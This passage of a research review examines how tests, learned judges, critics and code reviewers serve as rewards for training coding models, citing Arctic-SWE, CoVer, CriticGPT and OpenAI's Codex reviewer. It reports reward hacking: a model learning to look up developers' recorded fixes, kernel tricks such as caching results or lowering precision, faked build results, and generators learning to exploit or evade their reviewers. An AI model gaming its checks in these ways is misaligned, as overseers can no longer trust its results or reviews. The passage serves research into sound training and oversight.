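The clearest evidence that stronger tests make a better generator comes from Arctic-SWE, a project at the data company Snowflake that trains models to fix bugs in real software. Its researchers audited 21,099 training tasks from three public collections. They gave a language model the correct fix and the tests for each task, then had it try to write a plausible wrong fix that would pass. It succeeded on 5,351 of the 17,861 tasks that met the usual quality standards, or 30%. One task was to rename a class, but its 20 tests checked only that the new name existed, so adding a second name for the old class passed them all.

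The researchers then strengthened the tests for 4,889 of the weakly tested tasks and trained the same model twice, once with each set of tests. The model trained with the stronger tests did better on held-out tasks at every checkpoint. After 200 updates, it had passed the best score the other model reached in 350. It appeared to solve fewer of its training tasks on every attempt (29.0% compared with 40.9%) because the original tests had counted some wrong fixes as successes.

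In a second comparison, the researchers selected 7,500 tasks whose description, tests and reference fix agreed. Training on these gave held-out results 1.3 to 7.5 points better, depending on the checkpoint, than training on 7,500 tasks that had failed the audit. This experiment is weaker evidence about the checker, because they had also rewritten some of the task descriptions.

These results seem to conflict with Zhang's, but the conditions were very different. Snowflake's comparison of tests used only tasks with known weaknesses, while fewer than a third of Zhang's training problems had detected weaknesses. Snowflake's models also had much more room to improve. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 47.4% to 62.0% on SWE-bench Verified after training on 3,606 tasks with their original tests. Training on the 7,500 selected tasks instead brought it to 65.0%, but left its score on SWE-bench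 Pro at 38.3%. The model therefore made most of its improvement with imperfect tests.

Automatic repair can also introduce errors. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which 61.9% of the repair tests written by language models were defective and rejected the reference fix. Such tests replace false positives with false negatives. The experiments above suggest that false negatives are usually less harmful, but they can mean that no solution to a task earns a reward.

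Stronger tests can't prevent every exploit. In one Snowflake run with a 9-billion-parameter model, the training environment contained records of how the developers had fixed each bug. The share of attempts in which the model searched those records rose from about 5% to 99% within 200 updates. A fix copied from the records is correct, so even a perfect test suite would accept it, but the model learns only where to find the answer. Snowflake removed the records and blocked network access during training and evaluation.

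## Experiments with checkers that are themselves models

Snowflake could strengthen its tests because every training task came with a correct fix. New software has no such fix and often no tests, so a language model would have to do the checking. It could write tests, criticise programs, or score them without running them. Cohere's filtering study is somewhat encouraging because two language models selected training programs about as well as the better tests did. But most of the systems below rely on trusted tests at some stage of training, so only a few of the results apply to software that has none.

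### A model that writes its own tests

Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Solve and Verify*, trained one model to write both programs and tests. Their system, Sol-Ver, started from Llama 3.1 8B, which was worse at writing tests than programs. The base model wrote a correct program for 38.6% of MBPP problems but a fully correct set of tests for only 18.6%. One wrong expected output makes a whole set count as incorrect, so the gap is smaller when tests are counted individually. The base model's programs passed 44.2% of the benchmark's tests on average, and 37.6% of its own tests were right.

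To write a test, the model has to work out the correct output without running any code. In one problem, the function must convert seconds into whole minutes. For an input of 3,781 seconds, the model's test gave the expected output as 3 minutes in the first round of training, 61 in the second and 63, the correct answer, in the third.

Each round goes as follows:

1. The model writes several programs for each problem. It has already written the 103,280 problems itself, taking ideas from snippets of open-source code.
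2. It writes test inputs, predicts the output for each one several times, and takes the most common prediction as the expected output.
3. The software runs the programs on the tests. If at least one program passes every test for a problem, the researchers treat that program and those tests as correct. In the first round, this happened for 45% of the problems.
4. They fine-tune the model on the programs and tests that agree, then apply DPO, the method from Agent-RLVR that compares better and worse examples. The worse examples are the failing programs and the rejected output predictions.

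Three rounds raised the MBPP score from 38.6% to 41.0% and the LiveCodeBench score from 18.2% to 27.2%. Lin and colleagues report an average relative gain of 19.63%, but for LiveCodeBench they divided the gain by the final score. Relative to the starting score, the LiveCodeBench gain is 49% and the average is about 28%. The first fine-tuning step produced 6.6 of the 9.0 points gained on LiveCodeBench, and some of that may come from the model learning the expected format.

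A comparison of selection rules gives better evidence that the checking mattered. When the researchers required the preferred program in each pair to pass only some of its tests, they had twice as many pairs for DPO. But the scores fell to 36.0% on MBPP and 22.4% on LiveCodeBench, both lower than before DPO.

Even the strict rule can't catch an error that the programs and tests share. If the model misreads a problem, it may write a wrong program and matching wrong tests, and Sol-Ver then trains on both. Training raised the accuracy of the model's predicted outputs on LiveCodeBench from 20.1% to 41.5%, but the share of wrong programs that its tests accepted fell only from 20.8% to 18.6%.

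### Rewarding tests that separate good programs from bad ones

Reinforcement learning could also improve the tests, but it needs a reward for them. Rewarding a test whenever correct programs pass it would encourage trivial tests that every program passes. Nunez and Najafirad (2026), in *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests*, avoid this by comparing each generated test with trusted ones. In their system, CoVer, one model writes 16 programs and 32 tests per problem. The trusted tests give each program a score y, the share of them that it passes. The reward for a generated test is the *mutual information* between its verdicts e and these scores, which measures how much the verdicts reveal about the scores:

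```
I(e; y)  =  sum over e and y of  P(e,y) · log( P(e,y) / (P(e)·P(y)) )
```

The reward is zero unless better programs also tend to pass the test. Suppose programs A and B pass 90% of the trusted tests, and C and D pass 20%:

| Programs that pass the generated test | Mutual information | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| All four | 0 | 0 |
| A and C | 0 | 0 |
| C and D | 0.69 | 0 |

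The formula ignores the order of the scores, which is a weakness with only 16 programs. If all 16 had different scores, any test that exactly half of them passed would have the maximum mutual information and earn the full reward, even if better programs were only slightly more likely to pass it. CoVer also removes tests that duplicate another test's input or pattern of verdicts, and keeps 16 tests.

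Nunez and Najafirad trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO and averaged its single-attempt scores over five coding benchmarks:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 30.2% |
| Writing programs only | 33.5% |
| Writing programs and tests, with tests rewarded when all correct programs pass | 33.9% |
| Writing programs and tests, with the mutual-information reward | 35.9% |

Learning to write tests added 2.4 points with the mutual-information reward but 0.4 with the simpler one. Two independent runs of the full method differed by 0.6 points, so the smaller gain could be due to chance. Some of the larger gain may come from extra training, since the model learned from tests as well as programs at every step.

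CoVer suggests that practice in writing good tests also makes a model better at writing programs. It doesn't show that generated tests can replace trusted ones, because in every row the trusted tests alone determined the reward for programs. The method needs at least one trusted test for every training problem.

### A scorer that chooses which program to imitate

A learned checker can also give each program a score. Jain, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards*, used one in a form of expert iteration called µCode. The generator gets up to three attempts at a problem and sees the results of the public tests after each failure. One round of training has four steps:

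1. The generator attempts the training problems, and public and private tests label each program correct or wrong. The researchers add the programs to those from earlier rounds.
2. They train a scorer on pairs of programs for the same problem, so that it gives the correct program a higher score than the wrong one.
3. For each problem, the scorer picks the best program collected so far.
4. The researchers fine-tune the generator to write that program at every turn, whatever it wrote before.

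The last step treats any failed attempt as recoverable in a single turn. A correct answer depends only on the problem, so the generator can always discard a bad program and write a correct one.

Jain and colleagues trained two Llama models on the 374 MBPP training problems. They compared µCode with fine-tuning on the untrained model's attempts that ended in a correct program. The scores below use greedy decoding:

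| Training | 1B, MBPP | 1B, HumanEval | 8B, MBPP | 8B, HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.9% | 29.3% | 58.9% | 60.4% |
| Fine-tuning on successful attempts | 36.7% | 33.5% | 57.7% | 59.8% |
| µCode | 37.9% | 35.4% | 62.3% | 57.9% |

µCode beat the untrained model in two of the four comparisons and did worse in the other two. It beat fine-tuning on successful attempts in three, but it also had new samples in every round, which by itself can help considerably.

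Another experiment compared the scorer with the tests more directly. With the smaller model, choosing programs to imitate by their scores worked better than choosing any program that passed the tests. The scorer may help because it can rank passing programs and choose the most promising attempt when none passes. But it learned to rank programs from test results, so µCode still needs tests during training.

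### Judges that read code without running it

*Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026) studies how to train a judge that never runs the code. The judge sees a programming problem and two to five programs, exactly one of which passes every test, and has to pick that one. The researchers trained models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters on 50,000 such examples, using GRPO with a reward for each correct choice. Every wrong program in the training examples failed at least half of its tests.

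Random guessing would be right about 32% of the time. The best 14-billion-parameter judge scored as follows on new problems:

| Programs to compare | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 88.0% |
| Written by stronger models | 83.7% |
| Edited to make wrong programs look better and correct ones look worse | 83.7% |
| Wrong programs that pass 70% to 90% of their tests | 66.8% |

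The last row matters most for training a good generator, since many of its mistakes will be in programs that are nearly right. The checker needed long reasoning to resist misleading edits. Its accuracy on the edited programs was 58.1% when the token limit during training was 4,096 instead of 16,384.

Venkatkrishna and colleagues evaluated these judges but did not use them to train generators. They estimated that a judge would take about 300 milliseconds to score each program, and testing each judge in training would have required training another generator. Their experiment supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that such judges can reliably supervise much larger code generators. The judges always had one correct program to find, but a generator may write none. The researchers also chose the misleading edits in advance, while a generator in training could discover which edits best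 mislead its judge.

The study also compared filtering with GRPO for training the judge, using new samples throughout. Filtering had nearly matched GRPO in mathematics. In this study, the 14-billion-parameter judge scored 75.6% with filtering and 88.0% with GRPO on the familiar kind of comparison. On the hardest kind, it scored only 65.2% and 66.8%. Learning from wrong choices can therefore matter even when both methods use current samples.

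### Filtering with no tests at all

Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, removed tests and other outside feedback from training altogether. For the coding experiments, they took 9,168 questions from the OpenThoughts project and discarded the answers. A Qwen3 model then wrote eight solutions to each question and judged them in three stages:

1. The model guesses the question from the solution alone, then checks whether its guess matches the real question.
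2. It looks for factual and logical errors.
3. It decides whether the solution is complete and correct.

The model repeats each stage five times, and a solution must pass all 15 judgements. The researchers keep the first accepted solution for each question and fine-tune the model on these solutions.

Requiring so many approvals can turn a lenient judge into a strict filter. If each judgement independently approved 95% of correct solutions and 80% of wrong ones, requiring 15 approvals in a row would keep 46% of the correct solutions and 3.5% of the wrong ones. But a model that misses an error once may well miss it every time, and then repeating the question helps much less.

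The table shows the results for the 4-billion-parameter model on two sets of LiveCodeBench problems:

| Training data | Version 5 | Version 6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.1% | 37.5% |
| Its own solutions, unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.4% |
| Its own solutions, after self-judging | 49.0% | 41.9% |

The abstract reports a gain of 8.3 points in coding, but this is the sum of the gains on the two sets, which average 4.2 points. Training on the filtered solutions gave scores 5.5 to 6.0 points higher than training on the unfiltered ones. Some of this difference may come from a different mix of problems. Lee and Liang cite earlier work, Simple Self-Distillation, in which training on unchecked outputs improved a code generator, so such training isn't always harmful.

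A strict filter can also leave too little training data. In mathematics, with only one solution per question, raising the number of judgements per stage from three to five cut the average gain from 3.6 points to 1.5. With eight solutions per question, five judgements gave the largest gain, 8.4 points. In coding, one solution per question with three judgements per stage worked about as well as eight solutions with five judgements. Results at other settings varied irregularly, so the experiment doesn't show which filter is best for code.

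This is the most direct evidence that a model can improve its own coding without trusted tests, but it covers only one round. Song and colleagues found that self-judging models stopped improving after two or three rounds. Qwen3 had also been trained extensively for reasoning beforehand, which may have made it good enough at judging for the method to work. With the same method, the 0.6-billion-parameter model gained only 2.1 points on average in coding.

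### A critic that looks for failing inputs

*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) limits the judge's role to give a generator trained by reinforcement learning less to exploit. The judge, called a *critic*, reads a program and proposes one input that it predicts will make the program fail. Software then runs both the program and a reference solution on that input. If the outputs differ, the critic has found an error and earns the reward; otherwise the generator earns it.

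A correct program has to pass every possible test, so the single most damaging test decides whether it is correct. The critic's job is to find that test:

```
choose the generator to maximise, and the critic to minimise,
    the average of  R(problem, program, test input)
```

R is 1 if the program and the reference solution agree on the input, and 0 otherwise. The critic decides only where to look for errors. It gets no reward for criticising a correct program if the reference solution is also correct. A Qwen model wrote the reference solutions, and the researchers kept those that passed the dataset's original tests.

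They used two 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding models as generators and averaged nine benchmark scores:

| Source of the reward | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| (No training) | 50.8% | 55.1% |
| A fixed reward model | 49.1% | 55.3% |
| Test results | 52.3% | 55.9% |
| The critic's input, run on both programs | 53.2% | 56.6% |

The fixed reward model was trained on about 300,000 pairs of programs from a dataset with tests. Using its scores as the reward lowered the base model's score by 1.7 points, while using the test results raised it by 1.5. This fits the decline that Plesner and colleagues saw when a language model supplied the reward.

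The critic did better than the tests by 0.7 and 0.9 points, but these differences are too small to establish that it gives a better final model. It needed fewer test runs, 192,000 instead of 7.86 million, and used about 2,000 training problems instead of 22,000.

Wu and colleagues also tried a critic that did not learn during training. The share of its inputs that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, while the share stayed above 39% for a critic that kept learning. They found that the fixed critic's inputs became minor variations on earlier ones, which the generator learned to handle without fixing its other bugs. The final HumanEval scores were 92.1% with the fixed critic and 93.3% with the learning critic, a difference of only about two problems.

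Running the code seems essential to this method. In a similar experiment on writing biographies, a model trained with random verdicts in place of the external fact-checker's became less accurate than the untrained model.

### Practice in judging

Ruan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-Coder*, trained the generator to judge code as well as write it. They turned 20% of its reinforcement learning problems into judging tasks, in which the model sees a problem and another model's program and decides whether the program is correct. The model is rewarded if its verdict matches a label, which counts the program as correct if it passes more than 80% of its tests, so some labels are wrong. On the remaining problems, the model writes a program, and its reward is the share of tests the program passes.

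Qwen3-4B scored 54.2% on LiveCodeBench version 5 before this training, 56.6% after training on program writing alone, and 59.0% after training on the mixture. The judging tasks replaced writing tasks rather than adding to them, so the extra 2.4 points don't come from training on more problems, as they might in CoVer. However, Ruan and colleagues used the same benchmark to choose which version of the model to report, which somewhat inflates its score.

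They also warn that training only on judging makes a model worse at producing complete solutions. As in CoVer, tests still determined the reward for writing programs, and judging was additional practice.

### Choosing a better program or training a better generator

Three of the studies measured the effects of both run-time selection and training, though one did so only in mathematics:

| Study and benchmark | Untrained, one answer | Untrained, with selection | Trained, one answer | Trained, with selection |
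|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nunez and Najafirad, 7B, five coding benchmarks | 30.2% | 39.0% | 35.9% | 42.5% |
| Jain and colleagues, 8B, MBPP | 58.9% | 68.1% | 62.3% | 68.8% |
| Jain and colleagues, 1B, HumanEval | 29.3% | 34.3% | 35.4% | 41.7% |
| Lee and Liang, 4B, AIME 2026 mathematics | 59.3% | 68.0% | 69.3% | no figure |

In the first row, using generated tests to pick the best of eight programs helped more than training did, but the trained model still did better when both models used selection. For the larger µCode model, the benefit of training fell from 3.4 points without selection to 0.7 with it. Even the µCode scores for one answer depend on a checker, because the generator could revise its program after seeing public test results.

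Successful distillation could save many model calls, as the mathematics result shows. Lee and Liang applied the same 15-approval filter at run time, which took up to 168 model calls per problem. The trained models needed one call and scored higher in five of six comparisons across three model sizes and two competitions.

Run-time selection can also fail if the tests are poor. When Lin and colleagues ranked programs using the untrained Llama model's best tests, the MBPP score fell from 38.6% to 35.0%. Part of that fall may come from comparing sampled programs with greedy decoding. In the CoVer study, however, ranking by generated tests raised the untrained Qwen model's MBPP score from 66.3% to 76.0%.

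µCode allows a direct comparison between a scorer and real tests as selectors. With five programs per turn from the untrained 8-billion-parameter model, a random choice solved 59.3% of MBPP. Choosing with the scorer solved 61.1%, with the public tests 67.2%, and with both 68.1%. On HumanEval, the scorer did slightly better than the public tests, at 61.2% against 60.4%. A scorer also has to keep up with its generator. For the smaller µCode generator, a scorer trained on that generator's own programs selected up to 4.3 points better than one trained on programs from the original model.

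## Reports from working coding models and code reviewers

Companies that build coding models usually report how they trained a model and how it scored, but seldom publish controlled comparisons like the ones above. Their reports show which methods developers are willing to use at full scale, but usually not why a score rose. Some of these companies also build reviewers that help people check AI-written code, and a reviewer good enough to do that might be good enough to train a generator.

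### DeepSeek-R1 and its smaller copies

DeepSeek-R1 (2025) went through rejection sampling and fine-tuning between two stages of reinforcement learning. The fine-tuning restarted from the original base model, so it amounts to one round of expert iteration with the model from the first reinforcement learning stage as the expert.

DeepSeek then used the selected responses to train smaller models, which worked better than direct reinforcement learning in one comparison. Fine-tuning a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on DeepSeek-R1's responses brought it to 57.2% on LiveCodeBench. Applying reinforcement learning to the same base model for more than 10,000 steps brought it to 40.2%. Much of that difference presumably comes from DeepSeek-R1's greater ability, since it is about twenty times as large as the Qwen model.

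### What Kimi K3 earned rewards for

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters. In the technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot highlights reinforcement learning as a main part of the training after pre-training. A detailed reading by codepointer, in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, explains the sequence:

1. Moonshot fine-tuned the model on examples.
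2. It trained nine separate versions by reinforcement learning, one for each combination of three domains (general, agentic and coding) and three levels of reasoning effort.
3. It distilled the nine versions into one model. The final model writes its own responses, and the version that matches the task acts as the teacher. Each token earns a reward based on how its probability under the teacher compares with its probability under the student.

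In step 3, unlike in DeepSeek's distillation, the student learns from its own attempts instead of copying the teacher's. But the reward at this stage is the teacher's score for each token, so test results affect the final model only through what the teachers have learned. Kuaishou, another Chinese company, used the same pattern for a coding model with five specialist versions, according to its *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026).

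Moonshot designed its coding rewards to guard against exploitable errors. For tasks that involve writing GPU kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on AI chips, the reward depends on whether the kernel is correct and how fast it runs compared with an expert's version. According to codepointer, it also penalizes three tricks: replaying a recorded sequence of GPU operations, storing the results for inputs the program has seen before, and calculating with less precision. Each trick can make a kernel look fast without making it better, and each would work on many kernels. In experiments by Egashira and colleagues, errors that could be exploited across many problems did the most damage. In web development tasks, a project gets no reward if it fails to build or if the model fakes the result.

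A penalty list covers only the tricks that somebody has noticed, and the developer still has to set a threshold for penalizing them. For the launch post, Kimi (2026), Moonshot gave several companies' models up to 24 hours to speed up kernels. Most of the models lowered precision slightly, which Moonshot accepted because the results stayed within its numerical tolerance. Whether lower precision counts as cheating or good engineering depends on where the developer sets that tolerance.

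Over training and evaluation, Moonshot created about 51 million sandboxes, isolated computers in which the model can edit files and run programs, from 1.5 million different starting set-ups. A sandbox could spend up to 98% of its lifetime waiting for the model's next step, so Moonshot built a system that pauses it while it waits. When a task ends, the grader works on a copy of the sandbox so that grading doesn't alter the original. Copying doesn't by itself stop the model from leaving something in the sandbox that misleads the grader.

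Kimi K3's training also used rewards that did not come from tests. Rots (2026), in *Kimi K3 — a from-scratch implementation*, rebuilt the design from the technical report and lists an "agentic generative reward model", a learned checker that can take actions before it gives a score. Anyone can download K3's weights, but Moonshot did not release all of its training data, reward models and training pipeline, as Xu (2026) points out in *一百万Token之外，Kimi K3开始学习“暂停”*. Outside researchers therefore can't repeat the training with one reward removed to measure how much the tests, the penalties or the learned checker contributed.

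### More reinforcement learning on a trained model

The American company Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, built its own model from K3. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (September 2026) describes further reinforcement learning on K3 and gives scores before and after. The last column gives scores for Cognition's previous model, which started from a base model about a third the size of K3.

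| Benchmark | Kimi K3 | SWE-2 | Gain (points) | SWE-1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 44.2% | 50.0% | 5.8 | 42.0% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 68.5% | 73.0% | 4.5 | 37.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 | 81.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 21.5% | 27.3% | 5.8 | 7.6% |

K3 had already been through extensive reinforcement learning for coding, so these gains are evidence that more of it could still improve the model. On some benchmarks, though, the choice of base model mattered more than this added training. On DeepSWE, SWE-2 beats SWE-1.7 by 35.3 points, but K3 was already 30.8 points ahead of SWE-1.7 before Cognition trained it.

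Cognition's reward combines a pass-or-fail check with a charge for cost:

```
R  =  S − λ · C
```

S is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails, C is the attempt's cost, and λ is a penalty that Cognition sets separately for each level of reasoning effort. If λ were 0.1 per dollar, a successful attempt costing $1 would earn 0.9, a successful one costing $4 would earn 0.6, and a failure costing $1 would earn −0.1.

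The cost penalty also changes which tasks the model can learn from. When every attempt in a group succeeds, the cheaper ones still get a higher reward, so the model can learn from the difference. When every attempt fails, the cheapest one gets the highest reward, which could teach the model to give up early on hard tasks. Cognition sets each penalty based on the trade-off between cost and performance that K3 already showed, which should keep the penalty from being much too large.

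### What the before-and-after scores leave open

SWE-2's gains can't be credited to the checker alone, because Cognition also tripled the number of training environments since SWE-1.7, added tasks on following instructions, introduced the new cost penalties, and used earlier checkpoints of SWE-2 to find weaknesses in its checkers and harden them. Any of these changes could account for much of the improvement. Snowflake's Arctic-SWE project trained one model twice and changed only the tests, so its result is better evidence of what checkers contribute, even though its models were far smaller.

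Two controls from earlier experiments would help explain K3's gains. A run with random rewards would show how much K3 gains from extra training of any kind, and fine-tuning on K3's own passing attempts would show whether reinforcement learning was necessary. Both would be expensive at this size, and a company trying to build a better product has little reason to pay for them.

Some of the difference could also come from the agent program, the software that controls which tools the model has and what information it gets after each action. Cognition lists 88.3% for K3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, the same score Kimi reached with Moonshot's own agent program. If Cognition tested SWE-2 with a different program, the 4.5-point gain combines the effects of training and software. FrontierCode is Cognition's own benchmark and its main set has 100 tasks, so a 5.8-point gain is about six tasks. It would be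 surprising if chance or software alone improved all four benchmarks this much, but the exact size of the effect of training is uncertain.

SWE-2 can write and run tests while it works, and Cognition reports that it writes better tests than before. Much of the gain in its scores may therefore come from better use of test results, as it did with RLEF, so a higher agent score is weak evidence of better first drafts. This makes no difference to customers, since the agent can always run code.

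### CriticGPT and a benefit that nobody measured

Models that help people review code were developed for a different problem. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and the generator trains against the reward model. Training therefore rewards bugs that the raters miss. *Scalable oversight* is the study of tools that help people judge work they could not judge well alone.

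McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, built such a tool at OpenAI. CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, reads a question and a program and writes comments on the program's faults. Training it required programs with known bugs, so the researchers paid contractors to create them:

1. A contractor edits a program written by ChatGPT to insert a subtle bug, and describes the bug as a code reviewer would.
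2. The contractor checks that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three tries.
3. The contractor ranks several critiques of the edited program. Knowing where the bug is makes it easier to tell a useful critique from a plausible one.
4. A reward model learns to predict the rankings, and the critic trains against it with PPO.

Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases on naturally occurring bugs. The human critics had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per program. However, CriticGPT reported more nonexistent problems than they did. People who started from its comments and deleted the ones they disagreed with caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer nonexistent problems.

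The researchers also tested CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called flawless, most of which wasn't code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person who reviewed the answer with its critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Second raters working without critiques did so for 6% of flawless-rated answers. CriticGPT was therefore useful for finding bad ratings, although most of its critiques did not lead to a much lower rating.

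Better ratings should produce a better generator, which McAleese and colleagues call the ultimate purpose of their work. The ideal test would be to train one coding model on ratings made with the critic's help and another on ratings made without it. They considered this too expensive and assumed the benefit instead. They also note that the assumption could fail because critics may remove some human biases but introduce new ones. If every rater reads comments from the same critic, they may all make the same mistake, and a generator can learn to exploit it.

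### Training only the critic

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the human raters with unit tests. In their method, CTRL, a generator writes a program, a critic comments on it, and the generator revises the program. The critic receives a reward of 1 if the revision passes every test. Both models started as the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model, but training changed only the critic.

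The critic first learned from critiques that Qwen had written with the test results in front of it. The researchers then removed the test results and trained it with GRPO on 18,820 competition problems. At evaluation, the critic saw only the problem and the program. The table gives the share of CodeContests problems solved, averaged over five seeds for the main results:

| Feedback to the generator | Solved | Wrong programs fixed | Correct programs broken |
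|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.88% | – | – |
| Comments from the untrained model | 8.36% | 2.30% | 1.82% |
| Comments after imitation alone | 8.36% | 3.52% | 3.03% |
| Comments after reinforcement learning | 11.76% | 4.73% | 0.85% |
| Untrained model's comments, with test results | 11.76% | 3.88% | 0.00% |
| Trained critic, five revisions | 16.24% | 9.21% | 0.85% |

The last two columns are shares of all problems. After imitation training, the critic fixed more programs but broke nearly as many as it fixed. Reinforcement learning mostly solved this problem. The critic's comments then helped as much as those from an untrained model that could see the test results, even though the critic could not see them.

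The gain was much smaller on the other benchmarks. Five revisions raised the LiveCodeBench score from 30.5% to 33.4% and the score on MBPP+, a version of MBPP with more tests, from 77.8% to 78.7%. The critic also helped GPT-4o, a stronger generator than the one it had trained with, raising its CodeContests score from 20.6% to 25.5%. On LiveCodeBench, however, a single round of comments from the *untrained* Qwen model helped GPT-4o more than the trained critic's comments did. These results suggest that a weaker critic can help a stronger generator, but perhaps only on problems like those the critic trained on.

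CTRL does not improve the generator itself, since the Qwen model's score returns to 7.88% when the critic is removed. A developer could then fine-tune the generator on the revised programs that pass the tests. But with tests available, the developer could also collect passing programs without a critic, by drawing more samples. Six independent programs per problem, the same number as an original and five revisions, would solve at most 39% of the problems, and fewer if some problems are harder than others. Xie and colleagues don't test which approach would supply better training data.

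### OpenAI's reviewer for Codex

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's later reviewer, which works on real projects. OpenAI trained it as part of its Codex coding models, so the same model writes and reviews code. The reviewer reads a *pull request*, a proposed change to a shared codebase, and can search the rest of the project and run the code. The researchers found that both abilities helped it catch more serious bugs with fewer false alarms than reading the change alone.

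By October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI. It commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex, and 46% of those comments led the author to change the code, compared with 53% for pull requests written by people. Trębacz and colleagues conclude from this and other practical signs that the reviewer remains similarly effective on its own model's code and that oversight has not meaningfully weakened.

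That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence. The share of comments that lead to edits measures how useful the comments are, not how many bugs the reviewer misses. If the generator and the reviewer misunderstand a library in the same way, the reviewer makes no comment and the figure doesn't change. People may also give Codex different kinds of work than they do themselves, as Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge.

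They also tried to measure missed bugs, using problems that an earlier reviewer had found and a person had confirmed. The new reviewer caught a large share of the serious ones even with limited time to reason. But it consistently caught more of the known bugs in human-written code than in Codex-written code, where cutting its reasoning budget also hurt it more. This fits the idea that a model has more trouble seeing its own kind of mistake, though the bugs in the two sets may also differ in difficulty. Because a similar model had already found every bug in the test, the test leaves out the bugs that both models miss, which would matter most.

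### A training reward and a reviewer need different settings

Trębacz and colleagues argue against using one checker for both training and review. During training, OpenAI wants automated checks to catch as many mistakes as possible and accepts false alarms. These checks can also use information a reviewer lacks, such as the exact task requirements. A checker that reviews code for people has to guess the author's intention, and people stop reading its comments if it raises too many false alarms.

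OpenAI's rule for a worthwhile comment is that its expected benefit should exceed its expected cost:

```
P(correct) · (cost saved)  −  (cost of checking the comment)
                           −  P(incorrect) · (cost of a false alarm)
```

Suppose a correct comment saves 30 minutes, checking any comment takes 5, and a false alarm wastes another 10. If 53% of comments are correct, the average comment saves about 6 minutes, but if only 25% are correct, it loses 5.

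Made-up error rates for two checkers show why the settings pull apart:

| | Strict training check | Cautious reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty changes flagged | 90% | 50% |
| Correct changes flagged | 30% | 5% |
| J | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Correct share after one round of filtering, starting from 50% | 88% | 66% |
| Share of flags that are right, if 10% of changes are faulty | 25% | 53% |

The strict check gives better training data because it lets fewer faulty programs through. But three in four of its flags would be wrong, so people who read its comments would lose time on average. The cautious reviewer's comments are worth reading, but it lets half of the faulty changes through. It would still improve a generator somewhat, as long as its errors were random.

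A second difference is that a person can ignore a bad comment, whereas a training algorithm would act on every comment. Contractors who worked with CriticGPT deleted many of its suggestions, and 54% of the comments on Codex-written pull requests led to no change. Some of those comments were probably correct but unimportant.

### Whether better oversight also means better generators

These examples are relevant to AI safety. Researchers who build oversight tools generally hope to make AI systems easier to control, and some would prefer not to make them more capable. For code, it may be hard to do one without the other. A reviewer's judgement helps people only if it reflects whether the code is good. Once software can make that judgement automatically, a developer can use it to select training data or as a reward. By the simplest theory, any reviewer with a J above zero would then improve the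 generator.

OpenAI built CriticGPT to improve the ratings that train ChatGPT. Moonshot's training for *Kimi K2* (2025), the predecessor of K3, combined automatic checks with a reward based on the model's critique of its own answers. Training a model to review code may also improve its coding directly, without any reward from the reviewer. In the Critique-Coder experiment, practice at judging programs made a model better at writing them. OpenAI trains Codex to write and review code, but Trębacz and colleagues give no figures on whether the review training helped the coding.

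For short problems, a reviewer seems to add little to the rewards that ordinary tests supply, since the critic in RLAC barely beat plain test results. The case for relying on tests alone is less convincing for large software projects, where many tests are weak. Snowflake used a language model to find the weak tests, which takes much the same skill as reviewing code, and the repaired tests produced a better generator. Cognition uses earlier versions of SWE-2 in a similar way. In both cases, skill at finding faults affected the generator through better tests, without a reviewer having to score programs during training. So even when tests supply the rewards, the reviewing skill used for oversight can also make generators more capable.

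Companies tune code reviewers to avoid false alarms, which makes them poor rewards, but this is mostly a matter of settings. Trębacz and colleagues can make their reviewer report as many faults as possible, instead of only the most certain ones, by changing its written instructions. A developer with access to the model could do the same before using it in training. A stronger objection to using the reviewer as a reward is that the developer does not need it. Checks based on the task's requirements or a reference solution should be more accurate than a reviewer that has neither, and a company that trains coding models already has many tasks that include them. A public reviewer would then be most useful to developers who lack such tasks, and for judging qualities that tests rarely cover, such as security and readability.

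The best-supported reply is that training a generator against a reviewer can make the reviewer less reliable. This happened to the language model that Plesner and colleagues used in place of tests, and to the fixed critic in RLAC. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a generator may learn to write overly cautious or stylised code that pleases its checker, and say they watch for signs that Codex is learning to avoid its own checks. A generator can still improve a good deal before it starts to exploit the reviewer's errors, but the developer may have to give up some oversight to get that improvement. After such training, a clean review is weaker evidence that the code is sound, because the generator has been trained to get clean reviews.

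Keeping a second reviewer out of training would help preserve the evidence, but only if the two make different mistakes. OpenAI keeps the shipped reviewer's training separate from the checks that reward code generation. The reviewer and the generator are still one model, so they may share blind spots even if neither trains against the other.

### The comparison that would settle more of this

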